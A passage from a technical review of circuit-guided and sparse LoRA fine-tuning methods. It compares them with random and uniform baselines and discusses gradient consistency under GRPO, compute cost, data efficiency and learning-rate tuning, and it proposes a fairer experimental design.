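On the biology questions, the circuit beat the random set by 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention. On pattern completion, it led by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. This fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small and both tests are near their limits. A model that guesses on four-option biology questions gets 75% wrong, and the random set raised errors on pattern completion to 95%.

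A run in the opposite direction, in which Chen and colleagues trained the model to get better at pattern completion with no second task, is also consistent with this. The model reached 92% when they trained random components, 89% when they trained the circuit, and 88% when they trained the full model.

### Choosing from the later circuit

Chen and colleagues think the starting circuit fails because it contains the components the model already uses but omits some it will need later. Freezing the omitted components forces the model to learn by a less direct route, which would explain why the attention circuits changed more in the restricted runs than in full training.

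They tested this by first training all the weights and extracting the circuit from the tuned model. They then went back to the untuned model and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy was substantially higher on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, although arithmetic was the only target task they tried.

CircuitLoRA also uses a circuit found after tuning, so the starting circuit's poor results are not direct evidence against it. They are more of a problem for methods that score only the untuned model, such as Adaptive-LoRA. However, Adaptive-LoRA's layer scores before and after training correlated at 0.63–0.89. The importance of whole layers may change less during tuning than that of single matrices.

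Placement mistakes also do less harm in CircuitLoRA, because a layer it does not select still gets a rank-8 adapter, whereas a matrix that Chen and colleagues freeze is not trained at all.

A follow-up from August, by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tries to predict the later circuit without a full first run. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and record the small change in the weights, Δθ.
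2. Extend that change K times in the same direction, as a guess at where full training would end.
3. Estimate how important each part of the model would be there, and average over ten values of K.

The estimate is

later importance ≈ current importance + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where S is the rate at which the importance changes as the weights change. Suppose a matrix has an importance of 0.10, which grows by 0.02 per small step at the start and by 0.04 at the far end. With K = 10, its predicted importance is 0.10 + ½ (0.02 + 0.04) × 10 = 0.40. It would overtake a matrix that stays at 0.30.

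To test the predictions on Mistral-7B, Chen, Zhu and Wang either trained only the top 20% of individual weights or gave every matrix an adapter, with ranks from 1 to 32 and an average of 8. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Basis for the choice | Arithmetic, rest frozen | Arithmetic, graded ranks | Logic, rest frozen | Logic, graded ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 99.7 |
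| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 99.6 |
| Untuned model | 55.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 99.8 |
| Briefly tuned model | 87.2 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Predicted later model | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

On arithmetic, the predicted choice beat the random one by 55 points when the rest was frozen and by 24 points with graded ranks. This supports the ideas that timing matters and that a bad choice does more harm when the rest is frozen than when it gets a low rank. With graded ranks, however, nearly all of the gain came from the brief training run, and the extrapolation added only 0.4 points.

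Here, unlike in the May study, scores from the untuned model also beat random choice on arithmetic, by 12 and 7 points. On logic, they made almost no difference.

The size of these gaps is hard to trust. Training every weight gave only 15.7% on arithmetic, far less than training a random fifth, so something in the settings probably suited full training badly. (There is also a mistake in at least one table, because the method's scores on language understanding differ by exactly ten points between two of them.)

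Chen, Zhu and Wang included CircuitLoRA among their rival methods, and it reached 98.6% on arithmetic, 22 points above random placement with graded ranks. This is encouraging for CircuitLoRA, but the random run used a different spread of ranks, so it is not a matched control.

### Choosing single entries in an adapter

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering choose what to train at a much finer scale. They attach a LoRA adapter to every linear layer, freeze matrix A at its random starting values, and train only k individual entries of the B matrices. Training A too would waste part of the budget, because A receives no gradient while B is zero.

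To choose the entries, they run 50 training examples through the model and compute the gradient for every entry of B. One score is the absolute value of the average gradient, which is high when an entry's gradients share a sign across examples. The other is the average squared gradient, which is high when the gradients are large, whatever their sign. Scoring takes less than ten seconds. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a budget of 10,000 entries is about 0.05% of the 20.6 million available.

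Sehanobish and Lovering call the chosen entries a circuit, but they mean a set of adapter entries that should learn efficiently, not a subgraph of the model's computation. They don't test whether the set can perform the task alone.

For supervised fine-tuning, they trained five models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and averaged the results of seven tests. The informed placements scored only 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than the random one. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the informed runs used a scaling factor of α = 1,024 and the random runs used α = 32. The same change to an entry therefore had 32 times as much effect in the informed runs.

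The researchers name one exception, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They write that informed placement beat random placement by ten points there, but their table doesn't support this. With 5,000 entries, random placement scored 41.1%, placement by average gradient scored 43.3%, and placement by squared gradient scored 31.1%. In another run with a different adapter rank, random placement beat both.

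An experiment in the appendix is a much clearer exception. After supervised training on the GSM8K word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 13.2% with 5,000 random entries and 64.3% with 5,000 chosen by average gradient. The gap was 4.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.9 in a newer 4-billion-parameter one. If the random runs again used the smaller scaling factor, that could explain some of their poor performance.

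### Random placement in reinforcement learning

The largest and most consistent gaps appeared with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, four in these experiments, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. (Many versions also rescale these differences.)

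The method gives a noisy signal, especially to a weak model. If each answer has a 9.5% chance of being correct, all four are wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The informed entries are those with the highest average gradients. MATH is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Test | Untuned | Random entries | Informed entries | Full LoRA |
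|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 17.4 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

In the Qwen base models, random entries learned almost nothing, while the same number of informed entries roughly matched full LoRA. Sehanobish and Lovering also varied the budget and raised α from 32 to 4,096 in the random runs, but neither change helped. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, however, random entries produced 6.6 of the 7.2 points that full LoRA gained on MATH.

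Part of the rise from 9.5% to 64.2% may come from learning the answer format. The grader reads only the number after a marker that the prompt asks for, so a correct answer without the marker gets no credit. Another table in the paper lists the untuned model at 44.5%. If that figure is right, training with random placement lowered the score rather than leaving it unchanged.

### Gradients that add up and gradients that cancel

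Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the contrast to how gradients combine over many training steps. In this invented example, three entries of B receive gradients over four steps.

| Entry | Supervised gradients | Total | GRPO gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 18 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 4, −3, −4, 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −2, 3, 1, −3 | −1 |

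If a researcher trains only entries 2 and 3, supervised fine-tuning still moves both steadily in a useful direction. Adam, the usual optimiser, helps by enlarging the steps of entries with small gradients. Under GRPO, the gradients of entries 2 and 3 are about as large as those of entry 1 but nearly cancel out, so only a selection that includes entry 1 learns much. A random selection is unlikely to include entries like entry 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10,000 randomly chosen entries would include about five of the 10,000 best.

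Measurements on GSM8K broadly fit this account. The researchers compared gradients from different steps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.87 for supervised training and 0.08 for GRPO. When they added the gradients across steps, 93% of the supervised gradient remained, compared with 34% of the GRPO gradient.

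Two results do not fit. In Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO gradients on GSM8K were fairly well aligned, with a similarity of 0.41, and 78% survived, but random entries gained only 0.3 points. In the supervised run where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 13.2%, random entries failed even though supervised gradients on that task point in much the same direction.

The explanation depends on which entries receive steady GRPO gradients, but Sehanobish and Lovering also never check this. They compute the scores from supervised gradients even when GRPO follows. The squared-gradient score ignores gradient direction, yet it worked about as well.

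Location may matter more than steadiness. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, between 21% and 39% of the chosen entries were in the value matrices, which hold only 0.9% of all entries. Most of the chosen entries were in the first five layers. Random selection puts about three quarters of its entries in two of the three MLP matrices, because those are the largest. Overall, the random entries' weights changed about as much as the chosen entries' weights did, but the model's predictions hardly changed, which suggests that the random entries have little influence on the output.

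A score based only on the size of the original weights supports this reading. It uses no gradients or task data, but selecting entries with it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 34.2% on GSM8K under GRPO. Comparing the informed entries with random ones from the same matrices and layers would show how much of the remaining gain depends on which individual entries are chosen.

### Why the comparisons disagree

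Random placement has also lost in other trials, including one on images. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a trial on part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In that trial, parameters chosen by EAP-IG gave 6.9 or 10.6 points more than the same number chosen at random, depending on how the method was initialised.

The table sets these results beside the controls for CircuitLoRA and IFCLoRA.

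| Comparison | Treatment of the rest | Lead over random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, starting circuit, arithmetic | frozen | about 0 |
| Seth and colleagues, average of 16 cases | frozen | −0.1 |
| *Not How Many, But Which*, supervised, Alpaca | frozen | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| *Not How Many, But Which*, GRPO, Qwen base models | frozen | 6 to 54 |
| Chen, Zhu and Wang, predicted circuit, arithmetic | lower rank | 24 |
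| CircuitLoRA against RandomLoRA | lower rank | 4.0 |
| IFCLoRA against shuffled ranks | lower rank | 2.3 and 5.3 |

Timing could explain why CircuitLoRA and the predicted circuit did better than the starting circuit, but not fully, because IFCLoRA scores an untuned model and still beat a version with its ranks shuffled.

The random controls also differ in what they keep fixed. Chen and colleagues gave the random set the same mix of attention and MLP matrices as the circuit, so it would share any benefit that came from the mix. Random entries of B aren't matched this way, so they may do worse partly because they fall in the wrong type of matrix, as with IFCLoRA's shuffled ranks. RandomLoRA enlarges the adapters of whole layers, so the type of matrix can't explain why it does worse, though a difference in learning rates might.

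Budget size probably also matters. A random fifth or third of a model includes many useful weights, while a random 0.05% of an adapter may include hardly any. In supervised training with small budgets, Sehanobish and Lovering found that random placement needed five to ten times as many entries to match informed placement. CircuitLoRA's budget is closer to the large end of this range, because every layer keeps an adapter. The severe failures of random placement under GRPO are therefore weak evidence that CircuitLoRA's choice of layers matters.

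## Training data, cost and the strength of the uniform baseline

Even if using a circuit to choose layers works better than choosing them at random, an engineer still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra work. Wang and colleagues present CircuitLoRA as a more efficient way to fine-tune, but efficiency can mean three things. A method can train fewer parameters, which makes the adapter smaller. It can need less computation, which saves time and money. Or it can reach the same accuracy with fewer training examples, which matters most when people have to write or check the examples by hand.

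CircuitLoRA's results concern only the first of these. It matched rank-32 LoRA with 41% of the trainable parameters.

### Accuracy at different amounts of data

To show that a method saves data, researchers have to train both it and uniform LoRA on training sets of several sizes and compare their accuracy curves. If uniform LoRA reaches 80% accuracy with 4,000 examples and the other method reaches it with 2,500, the other method needs 37.5% less data. Results at a single size can't provide this figure, because the data needed to close a gap in accuracy depends on the slope of the curve. Uniform LoRA might make up a two-point deficit at 4,000 examples with a few hundred more if it is still improving quickly, but it might need twice as much data if its curve is nearly flat.

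Wang and colleagues used one training set size for each task, between 1,600 and 4,000 problems. The five addition and subtraction tasks vary the size of the numbers in the problems but all use the same training set size, so they don't show how the amount of training data affects the results.

No study of circuit-guided LoRA seems to have varied the amount of training data. The closest evidence is in an appendix by Zuo and colleagues, whose Adaptive-LoRA method selects layers by ablation rather than from a circuit. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,000 and 10,000 examples, using three seeds for each amount. The table shows Adaptive-LoRA's lead over uniform LoRA in percentage points.

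| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

Adaptive-LoRA's lead shrank for every seed when the data doubled, as one would expect if choosing layers helps most when data is scarce. But the leads are all below one point, and two dataset sizes are too few to show how the lead varies with the amount of data. The appendix also lists only the differences between the methods for these runs, so readers cannot work out how many fewer examples Adaptive-LoRA needed.

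Other tables from the same paper can't be combined either. Uniform LoRA on the smallest Qwen model scores 51.8% in a table for 5,000 examples and 37.1% in one for 10,000. Doubling the data is unlikely to lower the score by about 15 points, so the two tables probably use different tests or settings.

The small example counts advertised for these methods refer to calibration, the step that chooses the layers or ranks. Adaptive-LoRA uses 30 calibration examples by default and IFCLoRA uses 128, but both then train on an ordinary dataset. Adaptive-LoRA's main trial used 10,000 training examples for common sense and 5,000 for mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also varied the number of calibration examples from 10 to 100, and accuracy stayed between 59.4% and 59.9%. This shows that choosing the layers takes little data, but the test did not measure how much data the training needs.

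### The cost of choosing layers

| Method | Work before the final training run | Examples used for the choice | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform LoRA | none | none | none |
| CircuitLoRA | a full fine-tuning run and two circuit extractions | up to 400–1,000 | not reported |
| Adaptive-LoRA | switching off each layer's attention and MLP in turn | 30 by default, 250 in the main trial | 20–62 seconds with 30 examples |
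| IFCLoRA | switching off attention matrices in turn, plus gradients | 128 | 34 minutes |
| Aletheia | gradients | five batches | under 2% of training time |

CircuitLoRA needs by far the most compute relative to its training run. On the easiest addition task, one training run goes through 4,000 problems twice, which amounts to 8,000 forward-and-backward passes. EAP-IG with five steps needs about five such passes per problem, so the two circuit extractions took about 10,000 if Wang and colleagues used all 1,000 held-out problems. By this rough estimate, the whole procedure takes over three times as much compute as training uniform LoRA once. The extractions would matter less with a large dataset, because the number of problems they need doesn't have to grow with it, but the total would still be about twice the compute of one run.

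Adaptive-LoRA's calibration takes little time compared with training. With 30 examples, it took about 42 seconds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, less than 1% of the 1.5 to 2 hours of training. The main trial used 250 examples, which probably took five or six minutes, since 100 examples took 137 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues report that training LLaMA-3.1-8B took 3 hours 32 minutes with IFCLoRA and 3 hours 29 minutes with uniform LoRA. Calibration added 34 minutes to IFCLoRA, making its total time 18% longer. Peak memory was almost the same, at 44.3 gigabytes for IFCLoRA and 44.0 for uniform LoRA.

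### Why smaller adapters save little time

Since the frozen weights make up most of the model and still process every token, shrinking the adapters removes only a small part of the work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by an American AI company, counts the operations. For a square weight matrix of width N, full fine-tuning needs 3N² multiplications and additions per token. One N² is for the forward pass, one is for carrying the gradient back to earlier layers, and one is for computing how the matrix itself should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds the work of an adapter with rank R:

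operations = 2N² + 6NR

For a matrix of width 2,048, as in Pythia-1.4B, full fine-tuning needs about 12.6 million operations, rank-32 LoRA needs 8.78 million, and rank 13, CircuitLoRA's average, needs 8.55 million. Reducing the adapter's rank by 59% therefore cuts computation by less than 3%. The percentage reduction is even smaller for the larger MLP matrices.

In practice, removing adapters saves somewhat more than this count suggests, probably because graphics processors handle many small multiplications inefficiently. Zuo and colleagues adapted about a third of the layers in four models and found that each training step ran 8 to 13% faster than with adapters in every layer. Saket's Aletheia, which adapts only half the layers, saved the least time (16–17%) in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, where adapters are a smaller share of the total work.

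Training speed depends more on the position of the lowest adapter than on the number of adapters, because the gradient must travel back from the output through all the frozen layers above that adapter but can stop there. When Zuo and colleagues allowed adapters only in the upper half of the network, training steps ran 1.41 to 1.45 times as fast. The lower half then never changes, so they also stored its outputs during the first pass through the data and reused them. Over three passes, this made training 1.7 times as fast in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On a smaller model, restricting adapters to the upper half raised perplexity by 0.6% on programming tasks and 1.8% on English instructions.

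Ordinary Adaptive-LoRA gets little of this benefit because early layers tend to have the highest ablation scores. CircuitLoRA gets none because it keeps an adapter in every layer.

Small adapters also save storage after training. Zuo and colleagues calculate that 100 rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B take up 1.19 gigabytes if they cover all layers and 0.34 gigabytes if they cover eight. The difference would matter to a company that serves a separate adapter to each customer, but probably not to someone who trains a single model.

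### Retuning the learning rate for each method

A better uniform baseline could also shrink the accuracy gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked at 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates and using each method's best setting. The models had 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, common sense, programming and following instructions. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best and worst of the ten methods were only 0.84 points apart. On larger models, where they tested four of the variants, the spread was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

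Their results for PiSSA show that using a fixed learning rate can give misleading results. PiSSA initializes its adapters from the strongest directions in the original weight matrices instead of from zero. The table gives Gemma-3-1B's accuracy in mathematics with 64 examples per update.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
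| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |

At a learning rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, PiSSA appears to be 3.1 points better than LoRA, a larger gain than CircuitLoRA's average lead over rank-16 LoRA. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA's lead is 0.2 points.

Lee and colleagues didn't test any circuit-guided method or vary where the adapters were placed, so their results don't prove that CircuitLoRA's lead would disappear. They also mention a variant, LoRA-One, whose developers found a gain of about two points even after trying many learning rates. But the study by Lee and colleagues is a good reason to distrust gains of two or three points when researchers haven't tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.

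Zhang and colleagues' results on GSM8K word problems suggest that something similar may affect IFCLoRA. Doubling the rank of uniform LoRA from 8 to 16 closed only 28% of the gap to rank-8 IFCLoRA on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 19% on LLaMA-2-7B. LoRA+, which changes only the learning rate, closed about three quarters of the gap on both models. Uniform LoRA's main problem in these trials was therefore probably how it was trained rather than a lack of capacity.

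### How rank, scaling and learning rate set the size of an update

An adapter of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. The factor α/r turns this sum into α times the average piece. The Adam optimiser initially moves each entry of B by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The expected size of the first update is therefore proportional to

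r × (α/r) × learning rate = α × learning rate

Thinking Machines found that changing the LoRA rank had little effect on the best learning rate, which varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Learning curves for different ranks were also almost identical at the start of training.

This helps narrow down the possible explanations for CircuitLoRA's results. Wang and colleagues don't list their values of α, so the table uses different values to compare the first update in each kind of layer with that in an ordinary rank-8 layer.

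| Layer | α | Learning rate | Relative size of first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rank 8 | same | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Enlarged, rank 32 | same | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Enlarged, rank 32 | same | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| Enlarged, rank 32 | four times larger | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 |

If α was the same in every layer, the smaller scaling factor in the enlarged layers should not have slowed their early training, because those layers had four times as many rank-one pieces. The scaling factor would then be a poor explanation for RandomLoRA's low scores. But CircuitLoRA used a higher learning rate on the sequences task, which would have doubled the early updates in its critical layers, and a larger α would have increased them further.

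The cancellation depends on the scaling rule and the optimiser. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* describes rsLoRA, which divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, where the scaling factor also shrinks the gradient and so counts twice. Under this assumption, updates scaled by α/r would get smaller as the rank rises. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) address the need to retune the learning rate whenever the rank changes by developing a theory to predict the best rate. It is therefore safest to tune each adapter separately when comparing different ranks.

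### When extra rank should help

Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets and tried several learning rates for each. High-rank LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. The researchers conclude that an adapter learns more slowly once the data contains more information than it can hold.

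Other evidence also suggests that small adapters can achieve most of the performance of full fine-tuning. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained models to write clinical notes and found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning only at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter recovered 73–90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning.

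By this standard, Wang and colleagues' tasks are tiny. An answer of up to three digits contains about 10 bits of information, so 4,000 answers contain about 40,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on Pythia-1.4B has 1.6 million parameters, or about 40 per bit. Yet uniform LoRA's average accuracy on the nine tasks rose steadily with rank, from 78.0% at rank 2 to 88.5% at rank 32.

A shortage of storage can hardly explain this. Addition may require changes in more than two directions per matrix, or the low-rank runs may not have finished learning. They lasted only 100 to 500 updates, and Thinking Machines found signs that short runs need higher learning rates. If Wang and colleagues raised α along with the rank, that would also have made the larger adapters learn faster. In either case, uniform rank-16 LoRA with a better learning rate might catch up with CircuitLoRA.

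Wang and colleagues' learning rates for full fine-tuning also look doubtful. Their usual LoRA rate was 38 to 75 times their full fine-tuning rates, whereas Thinking Machines found that the best LoRA rate is about 10 times the best full fine-tuning rate, or perhaps 15 times in short runs. This supports the suspicion that full fine-tuning was too slow to finish.

The Adaptive-LoRA and IFCLoRA trials put adapters only on attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that rank-128 adapters on the MLPs did better than rank-256 adapters on attention, although both had about 0.24 billion parameters. Uniform LoRA that includes the MLPs would therefore have been a stronger baseline. Zuo and colleagues also list only one learning rate, 10⁻⁴. Adapting 8 layers instead of 28 changes the total size of the update, so the best learning rate for one setup may not suit the other.

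### A fair test

A fair test of CircuitLoRA would compare it with uniform LoRA at rank 13, which has exactly the same number of parameters. Both methods should get the same number of attempts to tune the learning rate and α. If uniform LoRA gets 16 attempts, CircuitLoRA could try four learning rates for the critical layers combined with four for the others. The researchers should choose the settings on problems kept out of both training and the final score. They could also report a second comparison in which uniform LoRA gets extra attempts that use as much computation as CircuitLoRA's first run and the search for its circuits.

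The random-placement control needs many random sets of layers, each with the same ranks and tuning as the critical layers. With 19 such sets, the critical layers would have a 1 in 20 chance of performing best if they were no better than random ones.

To measure data efficiency, the researchers could repeat all this with 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training problems. At each size, the first training run and circuit extraction should use only those problems, because a circuit from the full dataset would give CircuitLoRA information from problems that uniform LoRA wasn't trained on. Any extra problems used to extract circuits or tune settings should count towards the total.

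The researchers should train on each set until accuracy on problems not used for training stops improving, rather than making two passes at every size. With 32 problems per update, two passes through 500 problems take only 31 updates, while Wang and colleagues' learning rate warms up over 50 updates. Stopping after two passes would therefore make the small training sets look worse than they are.

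Such a test would take a manageable amount of compute. It would need 315 final runs to cover five data sizes, 21 placements (uniform, critical and 19 random) and three seeds, plus the runs for tuning. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, most runs would take no more than a few hundred updates.
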